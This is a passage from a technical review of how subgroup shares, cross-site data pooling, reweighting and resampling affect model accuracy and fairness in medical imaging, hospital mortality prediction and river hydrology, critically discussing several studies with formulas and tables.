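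Performance for a type rose almost linearly with its share of the training data. The average correlation was 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race, although the correlation for race varied widely and was only 0.40 for White patients. A straight line between the results at 0% and 100% predicted those in between with an average error of about 0.006.

A high correlation means that the points lie close to a line, which need not be steep. Going from no women to all women raised the score for women by 0.089, and the corresponding change for men was 0.050. With equal shares in ChestX-ray14, men scored 0.71 and women 0.60. If those slopes apply there, replacing all the remaining men with women would narrow the gap by

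$$0.5 \times (0.089 + 0.050) \approx 0.07,$$

which would still leave about 0.04 of the original 0.11. Meissen and colleagues did find that the most equal results in that collection came from training on women alone. In CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the scores were closest with 70% and 80% women.

These scores are not ordinary AUCs. Meissen and colleagues introduced a measure that, for type $g$, amounts to

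$$P\big(a_i > a_j \mid i \text{ diseased},\; j \text{ healthy and in } g\big),$$

where $a$ is the anomaly score and patient $i$ can belong to any type. If the detector gives every woman a higher score because it has seen few women, healthy women look more like diseased patients and the measure falls. The AUC within women stays the same, since diseased women's scores rise too.

With the ordinary AUC, the pattern disappeared in ChestX-ray14. More images of one type did not improve that type's result, and when men or older patients were added, the results for every type stayed similar or got worse. The straight line therefore mostly reflects false alarms when one threshold applies to everyone. That matters in a clinic, but a separate threshold for each type could remove part of the problem without changing the training data. Meissen and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that separate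 thresholds become impractical when a clinic doesn't know a patient's type or has to consider many combinations of types.

### Eleven mixes, many ways to split the data

The experiments so far split the records only by sex, age or race. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, compared many splits within the same data set, which makes it possible to ask why share matters for some types and not for others. They used four data sets:

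- coloured handwritten digits, which the model had to label as odd or even
- chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with or without fluid around the lungs
- photographs of skin lesions, benign or malignant
- online comments, toxic or not.

For each one, Alloula and colleagues trained a base model on a random sample, then continued training it on each of 11 equal-sized sets in which one type's share of the records rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Three base models and three random divisions of the data gave nine runs per mix. Rolf and colleagues' scaling law again gave unstable parameters, so Alloula and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy against that share and used its slope. They measured accuracy as the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases.

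In the three real data sets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy on a type is about 14 percentage points higher when all the new training records are of that type than when none are. The table gives some of the slopes, averaged over the two types in each split.

| Data | Split by | Whole network retrained | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Source of the images | 0.129 | 0.020 |
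| Skin | Place on the body | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Skin | Sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Skin | Random | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| Comments | Mention of race | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| X-rays | Front or side view | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| X-rays | Sex | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| X-rays | White or non-White | −0.003 | −0.002 |

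The true slope for the random split should be zero, so the measured slope of −0.010 suggests that slopes of about that size in the skin data can arise by chance.

The mix of sexes in the training data made a clear difference for the skin images and almost none for the X-rays. This may be partly because the skin models had 3,184 images for the second round of training, while the X-ray models had 22,353. When Alloula and colleagues repeated the X-ray experiment with smaller training sets, the mix mattered slightly more.

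The X-ray result also seems to conflict with Larrazabal and colleagues, who found that models trained without women did worse on women. But Alloula and colleagues' base models had already trained on a random sample that included both sexes, so a second training set with no women did not produce a model that had never seen women. This also qualifies Alloula and colleagues' claim that some types do equally well with or without their own data. When they trained models from scratch on each mix, the slopes for the loss (the error measure used in training, here computed on test data) were about ten times as steep as when they retrained only the last layer.

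### Three explanations that often fail

Alloula and colleagues tested whether more records help most when a type was rare in the base model's training data, when the base model predicted it poorly, or when its labels were unbalanced. They correlated each trait with the slope of the loss.

| Trait of the type | X-rays | Skin | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the base data | 0.06 | −0.10 | 0.59 |
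| Accuracy of the base model | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Label imbalance | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.95 |

None of the three works in every data set, so Alloula and colleagues call the usual explanations unreliable. The base model's accuracy was significantly related to the slope in both the X-rays and the comments, and label imbalance was very closely related to it in the comments. But these correlations are weak evidence for a general rule, because they rest on only 22 types in the X-rays and 12 in the comments, and some of the types overlap. Share in the base data was not significantly related to the slope in any data set, which counts against the assumption that rare types always gain most from extra records.

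### When the model represents the types differently

Alloula and colleagues propose another explanation, the *latent separation hypothesis*. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer makes a prediction from that list. If ill men and ill women have similar representations, training the last layer on images of either group helps it recognise illness in both, but if their representations differ, it needs examples of each.

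Alloula and colleagues measure the difference by the total variation distance. For two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$, it is

$$\text{TV}(\mu, \nu) = \sup_S |\mu(S) - \nu(S)|,$$

the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any set $S$ of representations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If 30% of ill men but only 20% of ill women have representations in some region, the distance is at least 0.1.

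The distance is measured only between records with the same label, so it can also detect types that have the same distribution of inputs but a different relation between inputs and labels. Suppose a high blood reading means illness in type A and health in type B. The overall distribution of readings may be the same in both types, but ill patients have high readings in type A and low readings in type B.

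Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the distance between the two types for each label. Alloula and colleagues prove that if two training sets differ only in their mix, the resulting accuracies $\text{Acc}'$ and $\text{Acc}''$ satisfy

$$|\text{Acc}'_g - \text{Acc}''_g| \;\le\; 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|$$

for each type $g$. The last term is the change in accuracy over the whole test population. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and an overall change of 0.01, changing the mix can alter a type's accuracy by at most 0.11.

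Each of the two models calls a patient ill if the patient's representation falls in a certain region. For either region, the proportion of a type's ill patients inside it differs from the proportion of all ill patients inside it by at most $\varepsilon$. Switching models can therefore change the proportion of the type's ill patients who are called ill by at most the change among all ill patients plus $2\varepsilon$. The same holds for healthy patients.

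A step in the proof gives a slightly stronger result. If a type makes up a fraction $\pi$ of the test patients with each label, $(1-\pi)\varepsilon$ can replace $\varepsilon$. For a type with 90% of the patients, the first term shrinks from $2\varepsilon$ to $0.2\varepsilon$, but for the rarer type it only shrinks to $1.8\varepsilon$, which makes that type's guarantee much weaker.

The theorem assumes a fixed representation, a yes-or-no outcome and a fixed test population. Retraining the whole network can change the representation, but Alloula and colleagues found that the distance between types stayed about the same across mixes. Under the theorem, a small distance limits the effect of the mix, but a large distance doesn't imply that the mix matters.

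The distance they calculated also differs from the one in the theorem. A representation can have about a thousand coordinates, too many to estimate the full distribution, so they compared the types one coordinate at a time and averaged the results. This can miss a separation completely. Suppose type A's representations are $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$ with equal probability, and type B's are $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$. Each coordinate is 0 half the time in both types, so the calculated distance is 0, but the types never share a representation and the true distance is 1.

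Small samples cause the opposite error by making the calculated distance too large. In the skin data, even random splits had distances above 0.25, which puts the limit on a change in accuracy above 50 percentage points. The calculated distance is better treated as a rough predictor than as a value for $\varepsilon$.

### How well the distance predicts the effect

The handwritten digits give the clearest test. Alloula and colleagues split them by colour (red or green) and by value (low or high). The types in both splits had equal shares in the base data, equal base accuracy and equal proportions of odd and even digits, so none of the three usual explanations predicts a difference. The distance was 0.17 for the split by value, about twice the distance for the split by colour, which was close to random. Accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply as their share fell, while the mix of colours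 made almost no difference. This makes sense because the model classifies digits as odd or even, which depends on the digit and not on its colour.

In each of the three real data sets, splits with a larger distance tended to have a steeper loss slope. When Alloula and colleagues retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. They call these equally strong, but each data set had only 5 to 11 splits, so a correlation of 0.33 could easily be due to chance. Distances were generally larger for differences in how the images were made, such as the view or scanner, than for demographic traits.

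To test whether separation causes the effect, Alloula and colleagues trained the X-ray base model with an added penalty that pulled the average representations of front and side views together. On five splits that had shown a large distance, the average distance fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average change in accuracy across mixes fell from 0.010 to zero.

This supports a causal link only weakly. The model's overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalty may have removed information that made some records more useful than others. A distance of 0.87 is still close to the maximum, where the theorem allows any change, so the theorem does not explain why the effect disappeared. A developer would also be unlikely to accept a loss of almost six points of accuracy to avoid a one-point effect of the mix.

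The most practical test used two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each already trained on more than a million images. Alloula and colleagues first calculated the distances between types. Types that differed in how the images were made were furthest apart, followed by those that differed in age, ethnicity and sex. They predicted that the effect of the training mix would follow the same order. Balancing the new training set by view or procedure raised accuracy, averaged across types, by about 3 percentage points, while balancing it by sex or race had little effect. Across all splits, the correlation between distance and loss slope ranged from 0.60 to 0.95.

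A hospital adapting such a model could therefore calculate the distances before deciding which images to collect. It would still need enough labelled images of the rare type to estimate the distances, and the method does not identify the best mix. Coarse types can also mislead, because the mix of ethnic groups among non-White patients may matter even if swapping White for non-White patients makes no difference. Alloula and colleagues tested only splits into two types and yes-or-no outcomes, so the method may work less well for numerical outcomes such as river flow.

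### Gaps seen without an experiment

In a fixed-size experiment, researchers can train on 100% of a type only if they have enough of its records to fill the whole training set. Alloula and colleagues had to match the size of their training sets to the smallest type, and Meissen and colleagues left out Asian and Latin patients because there were too few images of them. For the rarest types, most of the evidence comes from models that researchers trained once on whatever data they had. In such data, a type's share usually varies with other things that affect accuracy.

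#### Swapping hospitals

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to an experiment. It compares a model trained on CheXpert, where 7% of the training scans came from Black patients, with one trained on MIMIC-CXR, where 18% did. Each model had to identify X-rays with no sign of disease, using a threshold that gave a false-positive rate of 20% over all patients. A false positive here is a patient with an abnormal X-ray whom the model calls healthy.

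With either model, the rate for Black patients was 23% on the CheXpert test images and 25% on the MIMIC-CXR images. More than doubling Black patients' share of the training data therefore made no visible difference. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images to balance race, age and disease frequency, the rates for the models trained and tested on the same collection fell to 20% and 21%. Most of the gap seems to have come from differences between the test patients.

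The two training sets also differed in size, hospital and frequency of disease, any of which could have hidden an effect of each group's share of the data. Labels in both sets were extracted automatically from radiology reports, so similar labelling errors could produce the same gap in each. Even after resampling, Black patients had lower rates of both false alarms and correct detections for fluid around the lungs. These are differences in how one threshold works for different patients. The AUC for identifying healthy X-rays was about the same for Black and White patients, so the models ranked X-rays from both groups about equally well.

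#### Rivers with few gauges

For rivers, the amount of data predicts accuracy poorly. *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* reports the median NSE by region for an LSTM trained on basins around the world.

| Region | Basins | Median NSE |
|---|---|---|
| North and Central America | 528 | 0.54 |
| Europe and Middle East | 301 | 0.71 |
| South America | 170 | 0.58 |
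| Arctic (northern Canada) | 101 | 0.70 |
| Australasia | 85 | 0.47 |
| Africa | 75 | 0.19 |
| Asia | 38 | 0.59 |
| Siberia | 2 | 0.72 |

Africa fits the idea that scarce data leads to poor forecasts, but Asia had half as many basins as Africa and a much higher score. The rank correlation between the number of basins and the score is −0.14, or 0.29 without Siberia, whose two basins are too few to support much of a conclusion. With so few regions, neither correlation is strong evidence.

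Africa's low score may have other causes. The model did worse in dry basins, perhaps because it was less accurate for the short bursts of rain that cause floods there. It also used runoff calculated from a global weather reconstruction whose rainfall has known biases in the tropics. More gauges could help the model learn to correct these biases, but better rainfall data might help more.

#### Water quality

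In *Identifying Trustworthiness Challenges in Deep Learning Models for Continental-Scale Water Quality Prediction*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one LSTM to predict 20 measures of water quality in 482 American basins. The model's predictions of nutrients such as nitrogen and phosphorus were worst in undeveloped basins, which also had the sparsest measurements. Agricultural basins had more measurements and better predictions.

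Nutrients in undeveloped basins are also harder to predict. Xia and colleagues calculated how much of each measure's variation follows a simple relationship with runoff and the time of year. Across the 20 measures, this "simplicity" accounted for 95% of the variation in accuracy, whereas the number of training samples had no consistent relationship with accuracy. The model predicted several measures of dissolved minerals well, despite having fewer samples for them than for nutrients, which it predicted poorly. Because this analysis compares measures rather than types of basin, it doesn't rule out that scarce data reduces accuracy in undeveloped basins. But nutrients also followed the simple pattern less closely in those basins, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

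Xia and colleagues also suggest that high nutrient levels in farmed and urban basins may mask the weaker signal from undeveloped ones. That would be an effect of pooling, and training on different mixes of basins could test it. Error could also come from the model's lack of detailed data on fertiliser use, livestock and industrial discharges, a gap that probably matters most in farmed and urban basins.

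#### Predicting a return to drinking

Wyant, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance*, followed 151 people in Wisconsin who had recently stopped drinking. The participants answered four short phone surveys a day, and the models predicted whether they would drink during a particular 24-hour period. The overall AUC for next-day predictions was 0.91. The table shows how much lower it was for three types of participant than for the rest of the sample.

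| Type | Share of participants | Next day | Two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-White or Hispanic | 13% | 0.131 | 0.130 |
| Below the poverty line | 32% | 0.012 | 0.039 |
| Women | 49% | 0.043 | 0.098 |

Wyant and colleagues think the small number of participants of colour was probably a key reason for their lower score. That is plausible, but the other rows do not follow the same pattern. Women made up almost half the sample, yet had a larger gap than people below the poverty line, who made up a third. For women, Wyant and colleagues suspect the survey questions, which they based on decades of relapse research. Much of that research excluded women, so the questions may miss what matters most to them.

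Only 20 participants were non-White or Hispanic, and the 95% interval for their next-day gap runs from 0.06 to 0.22. A few people who were hard to predict could account for much of the gap. People who expect stigma may also under-report their drinking, which would make both the training labels and the test results less accurate.

The mix of first and later lapses may also matter. The models were much worse at predicting a person's first lapse than later ones, with an AUC of about 0.78 compared with 0.87 to 0.94. Participants of colour reported lapses in 6% of the periods, compared with 8% for the others. If fewer of them lapsed repeatedly, first lapses would have made up a larger share of their total, and their AUC would have been lower even with an equal share of the training data. Comparing the groups on first lapses alone would help to test this, although 20 people may have too few first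 lapses to give a clear answer.

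## Adding data from other sites

The experiments above kept the size of the training set fixed. A developer who has too few records of some type can also add more, but the extra records often have to come from another site with different patients, medical practices and outcome rates. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied whether to add records from another hospital, since such records can make a model better or worse at the hospital that will use it.

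### Lower variance, higher bias

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate its own death rate from $n$ records. It could add $m$ records from a second hospital, whose true death rate differs by $d$. If a single record has variance $\sigma^2$ at both hospitals, the first hospital's own records give an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. Pooling gives

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n+m} + \left(\frac{m}{n+m}\right)^2 d^2.$$

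The first term is the variance, which always falls when records are added. The second is the squared bias from mixing in a hospital with a different rate. Pooling lowers the total only if

$$d^2 < \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

With death rates of around 8%, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.074. A hospital with 1,000 records then gains from adding 1,000 outside records if the two hospitals' death rates are within 1.2 percentage points of each other. For a hospital with only 50 records, the limit is 3.9 points. A larger source has to be more similar because its records dominate the estimate. If the second hospital offers 10,000 records, the limit for the hospital with 1,000 drops to 0.9 points.

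Results from three American health systems fit this pattern. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, used 122,251 intensive-care stays to predict 12 outcomes, including death and the need for a ventilator. Training on all three systems instead of one system's complete data raised the mean AUC only from 0.810 to 0.816. Multi-site models helped most when local data were scarce, and local models became competitive at about 3,000 training examples.

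### Choosing hospitals by similarity

Shen and colleagues predicted deaths in eICU, a database of intensive-care stays at 208 American hospitals. They kept the 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 stays and took 1,500 training records and 400 test records from each. Adding hospital 443's records raised the AUC of a logistic regression by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

To find out in advance which hospitals to add, the researchers trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. If it did little better than guessing, they considered the hospitals similar. The more easily it could separate two hospitals, the worse a mortality model trained at one performed at the other. The correlation was −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation, but differences in age, sex, race and death rates had no significant relationship with the model's performance. At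 hospital 199, adding the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

The effect on the worst-served group of patients was erratic. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the lowest group accuracy from 58% to 83% at hospital 443, but lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. Some of these groups are tiny. Fewer than 2% of hospital 199's patients are Black, so 400 test records would include about seven of them, and two patients could account for a change of that size.

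### Choosing hospitals to help one group

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, used the same 12 hospitals to study racial groups. They trained each baseline model on 1,000 records from one hospital and tested it on 400. Then they added 1,000 records from one other hospital or, as a control, 1,000 more from the first hospital. In a second experiment they added only the other hospital's patients from one racial group, usually far fewer than 1,000. They used logistic regression, boosted trees and an LSTM.

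With logistic regression, adding any hospital's records to hospital 458's improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Adding more records from the same hospital generally helped, but records from at least one other hospital usually helped more. That advantage is partly due to chance, because the best of 11 noisy results will often beat a single one.

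Tan and colleagues tested three rules for choosing which hospital to add:

- the one where the group makes up the largest share of patients
- the one with the most patients from the group
- the one whose patients from the group most resemble the target hospital's.

With logistic regression, none of the three rules predicted the change in a group's accuracy, and boosted trees gave similar results. With the LSTM, all three worked for Black patients but for no other group. The similarity rule's failure doesn't contradict the earlier correlation of −0.30, which concerned the AUC for all patients when a model was trained only on the other hospital's data.

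These null results are weak evidence that a group's share doesn't matter. When a test set has only seven patients from a group, one prediction changes the group's accuracy by 14 percentage points, so a real benefit could easily go undetected. The results do show that a developer with data sets of this size can't rely on the rules.

The second data set, MIMIC-IV, comes from one Boston hospital. Tan and colleagues treated its elective, emergency and urgent admissions as three separate sources and again predicted deaths. Adding emergency patients to the urgent ones raised accuracy by 1.6 points for White patients and lowered it by 4.2 points for Black patients, though only 17 of the 746 urgent patients were Black.

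Tan and colleagues also report no significant correlation between the change in a group's share and the change in its accuracy in MIMIC-IV, but they appear to have paired the wrong columns. This analysis gives Asian patients the accuracy changes that the main results list for Black patients, and the other groups are shifted in the same way. With the correct pairing, the correlation for Black patients is about −0.25, so there is still no sign of a benefit. With only nine combinations of sources, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.67 to be significant.

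### Mean discrepancy

Tan and colleagues propose a different guide, which they call *mean discrepancy*. It is the difference between the fraction of patients the model predicts will die and the fraction who do:

$$\text{Disc}_g = \left|\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)\right|.$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is 1 if the model predicts that patient $i$ will die and 0 otherwise, $y_i$ is the true outcome, and $n_g$ is the number of test patients in group $g$. False alarms add to the sum and missed deaths subtract from it, so the two can cancel out. They can't cancel in the error rate, which counts both. The discrepancy is therefore never larger than the error rate, and

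$$\text{Acc}_g \le 1 - \text{Disc}_g.$$

If 10 of 100 patients die and the model predicts 4 deaths, it must miss at least 6, so its accuracy is at most 94%. But a low discrepancy does not guarantee high accuracy. A model that predicts 10 deaths, all among the survivors, has a discrepancy of zero and an accuracy of 80%.

In the eICU data, groups whose discrepancy fell after data were added tended to gain accuracy. Tan and colleagues take this as strong evidence that discrepancy plays a key role, but some of the relationship is arithmetic, because they calculated both numbers from the same predictions for the same patients. Discrepancy also depends on the threshold at which a predicted risk counts as a predicted death. Moving that threshold can remove the discrepancy without adding data or improving how well the model ranks patients by risk.

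The resulting rule is to add the source that most reduces a group's discrepancy. To apply it, a developer has to train a model with each candidate source and know the true outcomes of patients from that group at the target hospital. A developer who has those outcomes could compare the models' accuracy directly, or use some of the patients for training. Using the same test patients to choose a source and to measure its benefit would also overstate the benefit.

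### Recalibrating after pooling

Recalibration can also correct predictions after pooling. Tan and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each predicted risk with one closer to the observed frequency of deaths, without reversing the order of any two patients. They fitted it on 200 records held out from the same mix of hospitals as the training data.

The table shows the average change in each group's accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points. "Best", "median" and "worst" refer to the hospitals that supplied the added records.

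| Addition | Recalibrated | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | No | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Best | Yes | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Median | No | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Median | Yes | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Worst | No | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst | Yes | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that combining data addition with recalibration gives the highest best-case results "along with better worst-case outcomes". That is true only for White patients. For Black patients, recalibration reduced the gain from the best addition and increased the loss from the worst. For patients recorded as "Other", recalibration increased a loss of 3.4 points to 13.0.

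The way the recalibration was fitted may explain this. If 8% of patients die, 200 records include about 16 deaths, mostly from the larger groups and partly from the added hospital. The correction then suits the average patient in the mix, who may differ considerably from a Black patient at the target hospital. Separate corrections for each group would avoid that problem, but each would be fitted to even fewer deaths.

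They also argue that choosing the right data matters more than recalibration, because adding the best source without recalibration usually beat adding the worst source with it. This comparison favours data selection because it tests recalibration only on the worst source. The best source is known only in hindsight. Even if a dozen additions had no effect, noise would typically put the best and worst measured results about 1.6 standard errors above and below zero.

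### Two thousand patients with the same illnesses

Subbaswamy and colleagues found that their hospital model performed worst for patients with anemia and a nonspecific lung disease. They added training records from this group, kept the other records fixed and retrained the model, averaging the results over ten random samples at each sample size. With about 2,000 training records from the group, its AUC rose from 0.81 to roughly the level of many of the other poorly served groups. The overall AUC also rose.

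Subbaswamy and colleagues call the gap "largely fixable", which is optimistic. The other groups still scored at most 0.93, below both the minimum of 0.944 that the researchers had set and the 0.986 for all patients.

These results may differ from Tan and colleagues' for several reasons. Two thousand patients are far more than most hospitals in eICU could supply from a minority group, and shared illnesses probably make patients more informative about one another than shared race does. The original model had also trained at only one of five hospitals in a network, but the test patients came from all five. The added patients came from the other four, so they made the training data more like the test data in both illnesses and hospitals. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed to the gain.

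### More rivers

The clearest gains from adding sites come from hydrology. In *The Proper Care and Feeding of CAMELS*, the median NSE of an LSTM rose from 0.63 with 13 basins to 0.74 with 531, using nine years of data from each. Longer records seemed to help more than extra basins. Training on 53 basins with nine years each gave a median of 0.68, while 265 basins with three years each gave 0.65, although the second set had two thirds more data.

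The lowest score did not clearly improve. With nine years of data, it was −0.16 in the sets of 13 basins and −1.38 in the full set. But each model was tested on the basins it had trained on, and a larger set is more likely to include a very difficult basin.

In *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* (2024), Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues avoided this problem by testing all 531 basins at every group size. They divided the basins at random into groups, trained a model on each group and took the median score over all the basins. The median kept rising with group size, up to the full set of 531. Models trained on groups of neighbouring or physically similar basins did better than models trained on random groups of the same size, but worse than the model trained on the full set.

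One advantage of pooling concerns floods. The LSTM's prediction is a constant $b$ plus a weighted sum of internal values between −1 and 1, so it can never exceed

$$b + \sum_i |w_i|,$$

where the weights $w_i$ are set in training. A model that has seen only one river's modest flows tends to end up with a low ceiling. In the test period, more than 6,300 measured flows were above the ceiling of that basin's local model, but only 10 were above the ceiling of the pooled model. Other rivers' floods can therefore help a model predict a flood larger than any in a river's own record.

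The full model was still not the best in every basin. Kratzert and colleagues could not reliably predict the exceptions from the basins' traits or from scores in the training and validation periods.

In *Utilizing Earth Foundation Models to Enhance the Simulation Performance of Hydrological Models*, Qu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked at basins with no flow records of their own. For each of 100 target basins, they trained models on the 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 or 600 most similar basins, or on all 670 others. In one configuration, the model trained on all 670 scored best for only 16% of the targets, and a model trained on 400 or fewer scored best for about 60%. Qu and colleagues conclude that a smaller training set works best for many basins.

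The percentages are almost what chance would produce. If set size made no difference, each of the seven sizes would score best in about 14% of basins, and the four smallest together in about 57%. Qu and colleagues also identified the best size using the target's measured flow, which a forecaster would not have for an unmeasured river. A smaller set may still be better for some basins, but these figures don't establish that.

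### Weighting models from each site

Simple pooling gives every outside record as much weight as a local one. *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (Bayly, Tripodis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small sample from the target site to set the weight of each site's model. The method predicts how long a patient will go without an event such as a dementia diagnosis.

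It first fits three kinds of survival model to each site separately, to all sites pooled and to the target sample. The final prediction is a weighted average of them all:

$$\hat{S}(t \mid x) = \sum_m \alpha_m \hat{S}_m(t \mid x), \qquad \alpha_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_m \alpha_m = 1.$$

Here $\hat{S}_m(t \mid x)$ is model $m$'s estimate of the probability that a patient with characteristics $x$ is still free of the event at time $t$. The method chooses the weights $\alpha_m$ that best fit the outcomes in the target sample, with a correction for patients who left the study early. If a model was trained on target patients, the method evaluates it using predictions for patients held out of its training. A site whose patients follow a different pattern should then get little weight, even if it has many records.

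Bayly and colleagues simulated a target site and four source sites, each with 1,500 people. Two of the source sites resembled the target, and the researchers varied how much the other two differed from it. They compared the method with an ensemble trained on the pooled data, using the average squared error of the predicted survival curves.

With no target patients, the new method did worse than pooling when the sites differed substantially. At the largest difference, its error was 0.103, against 0.080 for the pooled ensemble. Without outcomes from the target, the method cannot identify which sites resemble the target. With 25 to 150 target patients, its error never exceeded 0.035, while the pooled ensemble's reached 0.082. The new method also did better than models trained on the target sample alone when that sample was small. At a moderate difference between sites, 25 target patients gave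 an error of 0.016 with the new method and 0.028 with the target sample alone. With 150 patients, the errors were 0.006 and 0.008.

The pooled ensemble was a weak baseline here because the target patients were mixed with 6,000 others and made up at most 2.4% of its training data. This made the share-weighted compromise described earlier almost unavoidable. The simulation also guaranteed that two source sites would resemble the target. When the sites barely differed, the new method was sometimes less stable than the alternatives because it had to estimate 18 weights from as few as 25 patients.

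The test on real data used 1,850 people with mild cognitive impairment at ten American Alzheimer's centres. Each centre in turn was the target, and up to 100 of its patients were used to set the weights. The new method predicted progression to dementia better than the pooled ensemble at six centres, about equally well at three and worse at one, Site H. At Site E, the new method's error fell from 0.147 with no target patients to 0.124 with the largest sample, compared with about 0.141 for the pooled ensemble. But the test sets were small. Each one at Site E contained 30% of the site's 124 patients, or about 37 people, and only about nine of them developed dementia.

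Bayly and colleagues say that the method worked best at centres with a close match among the others, but their examples don't support this well. The method brought little benefit at Site G, which they name as a centre with a close match, while Site B, which they name as isolated, was one of the six centres that improved.

The method also needs target patients with known outcomes, and for dementia that can mean years of follow-up. If those patients are unusual for their centre, the weights will be wrong for everyone else there. Bayly and colleagues did not compare the method with fine-tuning a pooled model on the same patients. They measured error only for whole centres, so they could have missed predictions getting worse for a smaller patient group while the centre's average improved.

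## Reweighting, resampling and worst-group training

When developers can't get more records, they can keep a single pooled model and change how much each type's errors count. Rolf and colleagues found that this helps most when a type is almost absent from the training data.

### Choosing the weights

*Reweighting* multiplies each record's error by a factor that depends on its type. To give type $g$ a total weight $v_g$ instead of its share $w_g$, the factor is $v_g/w_g$:

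$$L_v(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{v_{g(i)}}{w_{g(i)}}\, \ell_i(\theta) = \sum_g v_g\, L_g(\theta).$$

Here $g(i)$ is the type of record $i$, and the weights $v_g$ add up to 1. In the two-slope example, equal weights make each A record count 0.56 times and each B record 5 times. The best slope then moves from 1.9 to 1.5, and both types have an excess error of 0.25.

| B's weight | Best slope | Error for A | Error for B | Average over records |
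|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (its share) | 1.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With equal weights, the average error over all records, which are still 90% A and 10% B, rises from 0.09 to 0.25. The increase equals $(v_B - 0.1)^2$, where $v_B$ is B's weight in training, so small changes in weight raise the average only slightly. Doubling B's weight to 20% lowers B's error by 0.17 and raises the average by only 0.01. Moving from 30% to 50% lowers B's error by a further 0.24 but raises the average by 0.12. Equal weights are a convention, and a developer may well prefer a weight for B between 10% and 50%.

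If B makes up half of the people the model will serve, equal weights reduce the average error over that population from 0.41 to 0.25. They are then the best choice even for someone who cares only about the average.

### Copying, discarding and inventing records

*Resampling* changes the training set instead of the loss. Oversampling repeats records of the rare type, and undersampling discards records of the common type. With 900 patients of type A and 100 of type B, adding eight copies of each B patient's record gives 900 records of each type, while keeping only 100 A patients gives 100 of each. Both give the types equal weight, as reweighting can.

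None of them adds independent patients. Suppose every record is equally noisy and record $i$ counts $c_i$ times. For estimating something that all patients share, the data are then worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

equally weighted records. Equal weights for the two types reduce the 1,000 patients to an effective 360, and undersampling leaves 200. Anything peculiar to type B still has to be estimated from 100 people. Software that treats 900 copied rows as 900 patients will report standard errors for B that are a third of the correct size. If a developer copies records before setting aside a test set, the same patient can appear in both sets, which makes the model look better than it is.

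Synthetic records vary more than copies. The best-known method, SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), picks a record $x_i$ of the rare type and one of its nearest neighbours of the same type, $x_j$. It then places a new record at a random point on the line between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + u\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le u \le 1.$$

A developer can interpolate numerical outcomes in the same way. In the two-slope example, the synthetic B records would all be correct because they would lie on the line $y = x$. If the true relationship were a curve such as $y = x^2$, interpolation would produce incorrect outcomes. For example, the midpoint of the records $(1, 1)$ and $(3, 9)$ is $(2, 5)$, but the true outcome at 2 is 4. SMOTE also can't produce B patients who differ greatly from those already in the data.

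Sometimes both a type and an outcome are rare. *Double prioritised correction* copies only records that are rare in both ways, such as Black patients who died. It trains a series of models with different numbers of copies and keeps the one that works best for that group, so each group gets its own model. The copies also inflate the group's death rate in the training data. If 10 of 100 patients died and each death appears ten times, the data contain 100 deaths in 190 records, or 53%. The model will tend to predict death more often and so detect more deaths, even if it ranks patients by risk no better than before.

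Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, measured this kind of distortion in ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients. They balanced outcomes rather than patient types, making cases and non-cases equally common in training. On average, the AUC fell slightly, by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE. The predicted risks also became less accurate, with the Brier score (their mean squared error) rising by between 0.029 and 0.080.

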